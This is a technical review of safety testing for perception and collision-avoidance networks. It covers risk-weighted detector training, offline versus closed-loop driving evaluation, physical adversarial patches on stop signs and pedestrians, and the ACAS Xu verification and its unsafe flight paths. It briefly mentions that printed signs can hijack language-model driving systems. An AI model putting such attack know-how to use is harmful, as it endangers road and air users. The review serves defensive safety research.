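This weight is highest when there is just enough time to react. It is small when the other aircraft will pass at a safe height anyway, and just before a collision, when detection comes too late. In the simulated encounters, the aircraft approach almost head-on at about 50 metres per second each. Climbing 50 metres at the controller's rate of 8 metres per second takes at least 6 seconds, and in that time the gap closes by more than 600 metres. If the detector first reports an aircraft at the same altitude when it is 400 metres away, the report is correct but too late for the controller to make that climb.

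Suppose two detectors process the same 1,000 images, each containing one aircraft. In 100 of them the aircraft is distant and on a diverging path, and in another 100 it is near and converging, with ten seconds left. Detector A misses only the first group and detector B misses only the second, so both have a recall (the share of aircraft found) of 90 per cent. The probabilities below are invented, and risk here means the chance of a near-collision.

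| Situation | Risk if detected | Risk if missed | Weight of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, diverging | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Near, converging, ten seconds left | 2% | 42% | 40 points |
| Two seconds from collision | 95% | 95% | 0 |

If every image came from a different encounter, A's misses would cause no additional near-collisions and B's would cause about 40. The last row shows why the weight is a difference, because the situation is very dangerous but a better detector would not make it safer.

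### Putting the risk into training

Corso and colleagues add a second term to the ordinary training loss L:

L_R(s, ŝ) = L(s, ŝ) + k ρ_α(s, ŝ − s).

Here ŝ is the model's estimate of the state, ŝ − s is the error in that estimate, and k is a constant that sets how much risk counts relative to ordinary accuracy. The first term pushes every error towards zero, while the second pushes the model towards the errors that do the least harm in the closed loop.

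The detector needs a modified risk term. It reports an aircraft when its confidence score p, between 0 and 1, passes a threshold, and a yes-or-no step gives the algorithm no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore use a weighted average of the two risks:

ρ_α(s, p) = p ρ_α(s, 0) + (1 − p) ρ_α(s, 1).

In the example, raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 for the near, converging aircraft lowers the risk from 18 to 14 per cent, but the same increase for the diverging aircraft does not change the risk.

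The researchers also change the training images. They draw situations at random and keep each one with a probability proportional to its weight w, so most of the situations they keep are ones where failing to detect an aircraft would matter. The flight simulator X-Plane then renders these as images. The training set contains 10,000 images, the same number as for the conventional detector.

They first tried both ideas on a simulated pendulum that a controller balances upright using a camera. The new loss raised the average time before the pendulum fell from 234 to 492 steps, out of a possible 500. In a separate test with only 50 training examples, choosing them by risk raised the average from 152 to 500 steps. Too high an α reduced these gains, probably because a model that always predicts the worst outcome identifies no state in which accuracy could still prevent a fall.

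The team simulated 1,000 aircraft encounters in which, if nobody reacted, the aircraft would come within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally at the same time, which counted as a near-collision. They trained each kind of detector three times and measured precision and recall on 1,000 separate images. Precision in the table is the share of reported aircraft that were really there.

| Training | Near-collisions | Precision | Recall |
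|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | baseline | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk in the loss | slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Images chosen by risk | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the choice of images. The new risk term may have added little because the ordinary loss already raises the confidence score whenever an aircraft is present, and the risk term does the same. With the pendulum, errors can occur in either direction and one direction is more dangerous, so the risk term has more to correct.

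The changes in recall are no larger than the variation between training runs. Precision hardly fell, so the detectors did not become safer simply by reporting more aircraft. Someone choosing among the four detectors by their detection scores would have no reason to prefer the one with 37 per cent fewer near-collisions.

### Recorded drives and simulated driving

Researchers working on self-driving cars have measured how well a model's error on recorded drives predicts its closed-loop driving in a simulator, where its output affects what it sees next. On a recording, the next image is always the one the original driver saw, whatever the model outputs.

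Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer a car in the CARLA simulator. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between squared steering error on recordings and the share of trips completed in an unfamiliar town was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings included two side cameras. Those cameras show roughly the view from a car that has started to leave its lane, which is seldom present in recordings of expert driving. Of two models with similar average errors, one crashed on every trip, typically by mistiming a turn, while the other completed most of its trips.

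In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues tested two publicly available steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 random scenarios, both on recordings and in driving. A network passed the recorded test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the driving test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two tests gave different results in 22 scenarios for Autumn and 17 for Chauffeur, and in all of these the network passed the recorded test but failed the driving test.

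In one scenario the error stayed below one degree, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre. This is plausible because if the front wheels of an ordinary car stay one degree off without correction, the car is 1.5 metres off its path after about 22 metres.

The one-sided result is less striking for Autumn than for Chauffeur. Autumn drove acceptably in only 4 scenarios, so there were few chances to see an acceptable drive paired with a failed recorded test. The probability that all 4 would pass the recorded test by luck is about 6 in 100. For Chauffeur, which drove acceptably in 9 scenarios, it is about 1 in 800. An extended study by Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, reached the same conclusion.

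Codevilla's team had also found better error measures, such as one that ignores small deviations, but these worked less well on harder routes. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 models on 36 longer routes and found that two of those measures correlated with driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. Their own measure reached 0.69. It runs the model several times with random parts switched off and gives more weight to errors on images where the answers vary. Unlike Corso's weights, which depend on an error's consequences, these depend on the model's uncertainty.

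In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results and found that distance from the recorded path did not predict driving score across seven systems. A composite score for collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, though that is a small sample. The collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, and the system with the best collision score came fifth in simulated driving. The researchers attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but that explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the protocol behind those eight scores reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

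A driving score also measures more than safety. Under the stricter protocol that Wang and colleagues used for the seven systems, hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60 and each instance of driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70, so driving too slowly twice lowers the score more than hitting one vehicle.

A developer can still reasonably use scores on recordings to follow progress on a single design, but they are a poor way to choose between designs. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which error on recordings and failures in simulation fell together as models of one design received more data and computing power. This relation did not hold across different designs.

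### How much depends on the simulator

Corso's 37 per cent is a simulated result, and part of it may come from how the team built the test. The conventional detector was trained on images of aircraft at random positions and headings. The images chosen by risk used the same ranges of speed and heading as the test encounters, so the detectors trained on them had an advantage on the nearly head-on views in the test. The team did not train a detector on such views without risk weighting, which would have shown how much this helped.

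The simulated encounters are also simple. Both aircraft fly straight until the controller reacts, the other aircraft is almost always in the camera's view, and its position is known exactly once the detector finds it. Real aircraft turn, overtake and approach from the side. If the encounter model leaves out such cases, training by risk will neglect them too, and a detector could get worse at them while its simulated results improve. A pessimistic α doesn't solve this, because it only covers worse outcomes within the encounters the model contains.

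Whether simulated images are good enough seems to depend on the network. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with similar stretches of real driving. The Autumn network's average errors on the two differed by at most 2.5 degrees in 96.7 per cent of the pairs, but Chauffeur's in only 68.5 per cent. Aich and colleagues repeated part of their study with a small radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza. The plain error predicted the car's driving score better than the uncertainty-weighted error did, the reverse of their simulation result.

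The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one simulation in which other road users react. For the aircraft detector, the objection casts more doubt on the size of the gain than on the idea behind the method. Geometry and climb rate are enough to show, without a detailed simulator, that missing an aircraft ten seconds before a possible collision matters more than missing one on a diverging path. Corso and colleagues do not claim that their method guarantees safety, and they call for further testing before anyone uses such a detector.

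### From an acceptable risk to a detector requirement

In a follow-up, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, start from an acceptable probability of near-collision and look for the detectors that meet it. They describe a detector by its field of view and by how its chance of seeing an aircraft falls with distance r:

P(r) = y₀(1 − r/x₀) for r between 200 and 1,000 metres, and 0 otherwise.

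The constant y₀ sets the general level, and x₀ is the distance at which the line reaches zero. The team chose the line so that real detectors do at least as well as it predicts. In 200 test encounters, using the line in place of the real networks produced more near-collisions, as the team intended, and preserved the trends in safety across the networks.

A full grid search ran 10,000 simulated encounters for each of 3,528 detectors, about 35 million in all. The team's faster method shares results between similar detectors and concentrates on those that are likely to be safe or have hardly been tested. It accepts a detector only when there is 95 per cent confidence that the near-collision probability is below the team's limit of 0.3.

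As a rough illustration of such a requirement, suppose two detectors have y₀ = 1, but one has x₀ = 2,000 metres and the other has x₀ = 1,000. Near 200 metres their detection rates are similar, at about 90 and 80 per cent. But with one image a second, only the images at 900, 800 and 700 metres leave time for a full climb. If errors are independent, the first detector misses the aircraft in all three images in 6 per cent of encounters, and the second does so in 50 per cent. If one detection is enough to start the climb, only the first detector stays below 0.3. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because haze that hides an aircraft in one image will probably hide it in the next.

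The limit of 0.3 applies to encounters that would otherwise all end in a near-collision. To convert it to a rate per flight hour, engineers also need to know how often such encounters occur, which is part of the operational profile. If one occurred every 100,000 flight hours, a probability of 0.3 would mean 3 near-collisions per million hours.

The requirement is also specific to one controller and aircraft. An aircraft that could climb at 16 metres per second would need about half as much warning, so a detector with a shorter range could meet the same limit.

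## Traffic-sign attacks that fool the detector but not the car

For the aircraft detector, a miss mattered only while there was still time to climb. Similarly, a car has to detect a stop sign before it is too close to stop, and the detector's output well before or after that point matters much less. Researchers who attack sign detectors had usually counted the images in which a printed pattern on the sign made the detector miss it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how the same attacks affected a whole driving system.

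The researchers chose five pairings of a published attack with a detector. The detectors were three versions of the YOLO network and Faster R-CNN, which is usually slower but more accurate. The team printed full-size stop signs with the attack patterns, filmed them beside a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and ran the detectors on the videos to measure the detection rate at each distance. In a simulator, they drove a car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The rest of the simulated car used standard parts, including a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software.

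The attacks hid the sign from the detector in 5 to 71 per cent of cases, but Wang and colleagues report that the car never passed the stop line in ten simulator runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The 71 per cent figure for YOLOv2 overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance bands, and it counts every miss as a success for the attack, even where the detector could not detect an unaltered sign. YOLOv2 detected no sign of any kind beyond about 20 metres. Its miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged in the same way, was 66 per cent, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

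YOLOv2's short range also makes the zero result at the vehicle level weaker evidence. In a later comparison, Wang and colleagues included only the speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, which left only 25 mph for YOLOv2. It is hard to tell whether an attack works at 35 mph if the car already has trouble stopping for an unaltered sign at that speed.

### Why the car still stopped

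A tracker between the detector and the planner combines detections from successive images into a record of each object. With Apollo's settings, it creates a record after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row. Occasional misses therefore make no difference once the sign has a record.

At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the attacks on YOLOv3, the detector found the sign in none of the images beyond 25 metres, 38 per cent of those between 20 and 25 metres, and 90 per cent of those between 15 and 20 metres. At the 90 per cent rate, the probability of six misses in a row is less than one in a million if the misses are independent. The attack worked well before the car needed the sign, but stopped working just before the car had to brake.

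Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, including its braking distance. On average, the car passed the stop line in about 70 per cent of runs, up from zero.

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Published attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
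| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |

At 35 mph, the braking distance is about 20 metres. The redesigned attack hid the sign almost completely until the car was that close, and the car passed the line in every run. At 30 mph it did so in 80 per cent of runs. At 25 mph the braking distance is only about 10 metres. The sign was clearly visible to the car before that point, and the car always stopped. A further variant of the attack made the car pass the line in 10 per cent of runs at 25 mph.

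Hard braking also helped protect the car. These distances assume that it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. At a gentler 3.4, it needs about 36 metres to stop from 35 mph. The published YOLOv5 attack then made it pass the line in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another driving system. The same attack never succeeded with hard braking. The attack may not have caused all of the failures to stop, since YOLOv5 detected even an unaltered sign in only a quarter of images between 35 and 40 metres.

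Published attacks on pedestrian detection worked better than those on stop signs, even without redesign. A patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector led to a collision in about 47 per cent of simulated runs, and a redesigned version did so in about 82 per cent. With the two newer detectors, the original shirt caused no collisions at 25 mph, but it caused them in 60 and 80 per cent of runs at 35 mph. The claim that published attacks don't affect the vehicle therefore applies to the stop signs in this study, not to physical attacks in general.

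The stop-sign result has other limits. Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The original researchers could not supply their code, so Wang's team reproduced some of the attacks themselves. The 5 per cent figure for Faster R-CNN may be so low because the attack was made for a differently trained copy of that detector. Everything after the detector was simulated, and the team calls testing on commercial cars an important next step.

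### Four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks on four commercial car models. The researchers tried 30 combinations, each pairing an attack with one car's sign-recognition function, and 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, which failed in all three runs under two of the six attack set-ups.

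Three runs are very few for judging any single combination, since an attack that works half the time will fail all three in 1 case out of 8. But if all 30 combinations had worked as often as the original average, only three or four would have failed in every run, so the overall drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Owners of the vulnerable car are still at risk despite the low average. Cars of the same model and software version share the same weakness, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. This is a common-cause failure across a whole fleet, and an attacker can choose which model to target.

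The study's main explanation is that many commercial systems have a spatial memory. Once the car detects a sign, it keeps it in memory until it has driven past the sign's position. The simulator's tracker dropped a sign after enough consecutive missed detections, but this memory keeps it no matter how many follow. An attack that hides the sign in most images but not all therefore fails.

Memory is probably not the whole explanation, because one of the four cars showed no sign of having it and still resisted every attack. The attacks may also have been too closely fitted to the detectors they were made for. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an older attack that makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none. It worked in 98.6 per cent of images on YOLOv3, its original target,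 but in only 0.9 per cent on YOLOv4. A manufacturer's own detector could easily differ from YOLOv3 more than YOLOv4 does.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. The researchers drove at 5 mph on a rooftop. At that speed, a camera with a fixed frame rate takes seven times as many images per metre as it does at 35 mph, so the detector had many more chances to find a hidden sign than it would have on a road.

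### Hiding a sign and inventing one

Memory has the opposite effect on attacks that invent a sign. Let pᵢ be the probability that an attack fools the detector at moment i, and suppose that the car has n such moments as it approaches. If a single detection is enough for the memory, and if the moments are independent, then

hiding succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

inventing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

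To hide a sign, the attack has to work at every moment. To invent one, it has to work only once.

Suppose a detector has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a stop sign at each of 20 independent moments, and the car registers a sign if the detector reports one at least once. If the sign is real and a pattern is hiding it, the attack works at 90 per cent of moments, but it must work at all 20 to fool the car, and the chance of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If there is no sign and a pattern on a billboard imitates one, the attack works at only 10 per cent of moments, but the chance that it fools the car is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, because it needs to work only once.

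Twenty moments make the contrast clear, but the study's calculations use two to five, and memory helps less against hiding attacks over so few. The last row of the table adds a stricter rule, under which the car registers a sign only after the detector reports it four times in a row, as Apollo's tracker does.

| Reports needed | Moments | Hiding succeeds | Inventing succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 90% | 10% |
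| One | 2 | 81% | 19% |
| One | 5 | 59% | 41% |
| One | 20 | 12% | 88% |
| Four in a row | 20 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates invented signs, but the car will almost certainly fail to register the hidden one. Unless the detector changes, a designer can reduce one risk only by increasing the other. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does, since a missed stop sign can lead to a collision at a junction and a needless stop can lead to a rear-end collision. A better detector would reduce both risks, which is one reason to want robustness even in a car that reliably remembers the signs it has detected.

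This assumes that the 20 moments are independent, which is doubtful because successive images are much alike, as with the aircraft detector. If all 20 moments always had the same outcome, hiding a sign would succeed 90 per cent of the time and inventing one 10 per cent, as with a single image, so memory would make no difference. Real cars are somewhere between full independence and this case.

The same issue affects the 2023 simulation, which deleted detections at random and so treated images within a distance band as independent. A tracker drops a sign only after several consecutive misses, and real misses are more likely than random ones to be consecutive. The simulated car may therefore have been safer than a real one with the same average detection rates.

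### Newer tests of invented signs

Ma and colleagues developed a new attack that makes cars detect non-existent signs and tested it on two commercial cars. In 97 per cent of runs, the car's display showed a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing sign. This rate is higher than 6.67 per cent, as expected from the arithmetic, but the two studies used different attacks, so memory can't explain the whole difference. Ma's team recorded only what appeared on the display and did not test whether the cars would have slowed down.

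Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where the new attack caused a needless stop in all ten runs and three earlier attacks caused none. They attribute the difference to detection distance. The detector recognised one of the earlier patterns only within about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision, but recognised the new one from 30 metres. A single detection may be enough for a sign to enter the memory, but it must also happen early enough for the car to act on it.

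How long the false sign lasts can also matter. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, simulated pedestrians whose T-shirts carried a pattern that the detector took for a stop sign. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, even though the detector's output favoured a stop sign. Two pedestrians who each wore half of a larger pattern also failed to stop it when they stood still. When they walked along with the car and stayed in its view, it stopped in up to half of the runs. The driving system evidently needed more than one report, so it behaved more like the last row of the table than the rows above it.

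Attacks on emergency braking may need much less time. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two images. In a real-world driving test, a false distance lasting half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. Emergency braking cannot wait for several seconds of consistent evidence when a child runs into the road, so designers have less room to filter out false alarms.

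### Systems with less protection after the detector

A stop sign is easy to remember because it stays in one place, whereas a car has to correct its steering continuously. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 stop-sign result as a central reason for testing attacks on complete vehicles. It also cites earlier work by Sato and colleagues, in which patterns on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

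Some newer driving systems replace the separate detector, tracker and planner with a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patterns against such planners on recorded drives. For one planner, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent. The planned paths never left the road or entered the wrong lane; the danger was mostly from frontal collisions. Because the drives were recorded, the result doesn't show how often a car would have recovered a moment later. Research systems built on language models can also take the text on a sign as an instruction, as The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports.

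Drivers and automatic safety functions can also intervene. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated both and found that timely intervention was important in preventing accidents. They also found that safety functions can conflict, so adding one does not necessarily make the car safer.

The gap between results on recordings and results in driving that Ul Haq and colleagues found in a simulator also appears in a real car. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 kinds of disturbance, such as artificial rain, blur and noise, to the camera and lidar data of a full-size Volkswagen. None was a deliberate attack. They tested two systems, one of which was a network that steers directly from camera images. Some disturbances that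 hardly changed this network's average error on recordings made the car leave its lane or collide on a real street. In the other system, which used lidar and had separate stages for perception, planning and control, the disturbances consistently reduced the number of objects detected, but that loss poorly predicted driving failures.

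## A collision-avoidance network with proven properties and unsafe flight paths

The results for stop signs and street driving came from tests, which cover only the cases that someone runs. For a small network, researchers can also try to prove that the output is acceptable for every input in a stated range. Much of this work uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In 2017, researchers proved that prototype networks for this system had several sensible properties. In 2022, two other researchers showed that the same networks could steer an aircraft into a collision.

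### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and once a second gives its own drone one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which orders no turn. The designers worked out the advice in advance with dynamic programming, the kind of backward calculation that Corso and colleagues later used for missed aircraft. This produced a large table that scores each advisory in each situation, where the lowest score is best.

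Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance ρ to the intruder, its direction θ as seen from the drone, its heading ψ relative to the drone's, the two speeds v_own and v_int, the time τ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the avionics of the time. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 nodes, with about 13,000 parameters in total. All 45 fit into 3 megabytes, which makes them roughly 1,000 times smaller than the table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

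These networks were an early prototype, and the adopted standard describes a different design. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) refers to lookup tables and describes one module for turns and another for climbs and descents. The networks output only turn commands. Their failures are therefore not evidence that an ACAS Xu system built to the standard is unsafe.

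### Proofs about a single decision

Each node in the networks calculates a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer and outputs max(0, z), a function called a ReLU that is linear on either side of zero. If it is known which nodes have a positive z, the network reduces to linear equations, and the standard simplex algorithm can decide whether any input satisfies them. But with 300 nodes, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check.

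An invented network with one input and two nodes shows the principle. Its output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

To prove that y never exceeds 1 for x between −1 and 1, a program searches for a violation. If x is positive or zero, y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, y equals −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds for every x in the range.

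*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that avoids checking most of the cases. It temporarily allows a node's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistency. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same node five times. It also narrows each node's range of possible values as it runs. Often, after it had split on about a tenth of the nodes, these ranges determined which case applied to each of the others.

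One of the properties they tested, φ₃, requires that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network does not answer "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distance in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

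Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours of computing. Testing could not have proved it, because the range is continuous.

Satisfying φ₃ does little to prevent a collision, though. The two aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second and will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet to the side. A near-collision means less than 500 feet of horizontal separation with no vertical separation. If the aircraft are at the same height, every situation φ₃ covers therefore ends in a near-collision, whatever the network advises.

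Katz and colleagues tested ten such properties, with mixed results.

| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| φ₂ | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| φ₃ | If the intruder is close and head-on, the answer is not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
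| φ₇ | If vertical separation is large, the network never orders a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested |
| φ₈ | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was a weak left turn, the network repeats it or answers "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |

The team judged the failures of φ₂ acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. For φ₈, they found an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and they planned to retrain the network.

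Katz and colleagues also proved local robustness, the stability of the output around a single input, at several arbitrarily chosen points. At one of these points, changing the input by 0.05 could alter the advisory, but changing it by 0.025 could not. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so the team did not claim that its proofs were certain to be correct. Julian and Kochenderfer, who had both worked on Reluplex, wrote in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) that the proven properties were "only sanity checks" and did not guarantee safety over time.

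### Working backwards from a near-collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks in closed loop with the motion of the aircraft. They made assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the drone obeys every advisory instantly and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The drone flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. An encounter can start at any angle, but it must start outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres).

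Bak and Tran begin with the near-collisions and divide them into cells by position, speed, heading and last advisory. Their coarsest grid has about 1.27 million cells. For each cell they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. While the drone turns at a fixed rate, this calculation is exact:

s(t − 1) = e⁻ᴬ s(t).

Here s(t) lists the positions and velocities of both aircraft at time t, and the matrix A depends on the turn rate.

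In many of these earlier states, the network would have given a different advisory, so Bak and Tran run it on each state and keep only those where it gives the required one. Exact inputs would leave infinitely many states to check, so they round the inputs to a grid, which makes the number finite. They then repeat the calculation from the remaining states, going back one more second each time. If no states remain, the rounded system cannot reach that near-collision. If they reach a state outside the system's range, a permitted encounter leads to the near-collision.

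An encounter that is unsafe with rounded inputs might be safe with exact ones, so the researchers replay it forwards on the original networks. If the aircraft stay apart, the researchers make the grid finer and search again.

### Turning back into the intruder's path

With the original networks, the first search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, the drone starts turning as soon as the intruder comes into range, but at 140 feet per second it is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this.

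In another, more troubling case, a drone flying at 114 feet per second has already crossed the path of an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The system orders a weak right turn when the intruder is still 54,500 feet away. It then keeps ordering right turns for 54 seconds, until the drone has turned almost 90 degrees and the aircraft are 253 feet apart.

The starting positions and speeds are enough to calculate how close the aircraft would have come if the drone had stopped turning earlier and flown straight.

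| Drone turns for | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | about 4,250 feet |
| 10 seconds | about 2,800 feet |
| 20 seconds | about 1,600 feet |
| 30 seconds | about 770 feet |
| 40 seconds | about 310 feet |

Without the system, the aircraft would have passed each other with more than eight times the required separation. No single advisory was responsible for the near-collision, since each second of turning reduced the separation by at most about 150 feet. An engineer who examined any one of the early turns would have found the drone still well clear of danger.

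None of the ten properties rules out the first turn. The closest is φ₆, which requires "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder to the side or behind, and which Reluplex proved. But it applies only if the intruder's course is within 0.3 degrees of the opposite of the drone's, and here the two courses differ by only 17 degrees. More properties could fill this particular gap, but they would still be statements about single decisions. They have the form "for every state s in this range, the advisory a(s) is acceptable". Safety over time also depends on how the aircraft move:

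s(t + 1) = F(s(t), a(s(t))), and s(t) is never a near-collision.

F gives the positions and velocities one second later. To prove this second statement, an engineer needs a set of states that the system never leaves and that includes every permitted starting state but no near-collision. The ten properties do not provide such a set. They do not involve F, so they would still hold for a drone that turned at half the ordered rate.

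### How often random simulation finds these paths

Bak and Tran also simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions. With both aircraft at the same height throughout (in-plane), each batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With the aircraft approaching each other's height during the encounter (out-of-plane), the average was 0.07, so more than 90% of batches would contain none. The drone flew at 452 feet per second or less in all the simulated near-collisions, but the backward search found an in-plane case at 882 feet per second and an out-of-plane case at 964.

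Seventeen failures in 1.5 million simulations is about 1 in 88,000. The simulations drew speeds and angles evenly from the permitted ranges, so such encounters could be more or less common in real operation. The intruder in the turn-back case flies at 750 miles per hour, faster than an airliner, which makes that case less alarming in practice. But another failure happens at fairly ordinary speeds, with the intruder flying at 266 miles per hour and the drone at 76.

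Bak and Tran suspect this slower case results from how the system represents direction. An intruder directly behind the drone has a direction of either −π or π. When it drifts from one side to the other, the input jumps from one end of its range to the other, although the aircraft have hardly moved. At that moment the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. A local robustness proof could miss this because it only compares inputs that are numerically close, and these two are at opposite ends of the range.

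Developers of collision-avoidance systems often compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system. By this measure, a system that prevents 95 of 100 near-collisions and causes 2 new ones does very well. The comparison is a reasonable way to decide whether a system is worth having, but it gives developers no reason to look for the two near-collisions the system causes. The study also does not show whether compression caused the bad turns, because Bak and Tran analysed the networks and not the table the networks imitate.

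### When a closed-loop proof succeeds

Many of the unsafe encounters had a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Within that range, they proved the version with rounded inputs safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and they found a marginal near-collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second, where the aircraft came within 498.5 feet of each other.

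The proof does not cover the original networks, but a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product, and the proof would then apply to the system that flies. The analysis checks for near-collisions only once a second, which is a more serious limitation. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. The speed limit also excludes most drones, since 1,000 feet per second is close to the speed of sound.

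Julian and Kochenderfer had already produced closed-loop proofs for two simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, one for climb and descent advisories and one for turn advisories. They divided the possible encounters into cells, used verification tools to find every advisory the network might give in each cell, and worked forwards to calculate every cell the aircraft could reach a second later. This overestimates what can happen, so if no near-collision appears, none is possible under the assumed motion, but one that does appear may not be possible either. Their method can also allow for sensor errors and pilots who react late, which Bak and Tran's idealised analysis leaves out.

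The vertical system's networks gave the same advisory as the table only 94.9 per cent of the time, but the researchers could still prove them safe for a limited range of aircraft motion. The networks therefore did not have to imitate the table closely to be safe. The analysis of the horizontal system fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. According to Bak and Tran, that analysis took 227 hours of processor time, while their own method proved a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute.

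All these proofs depend on assumptions about how the intruder may manoeuvre. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer object in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier analyses are of limited value in real airspace because they assume severe restrictions on the intruder's manoeuvres. But some restriction is unavoidable, because no advisory can save a slow drone from a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it.

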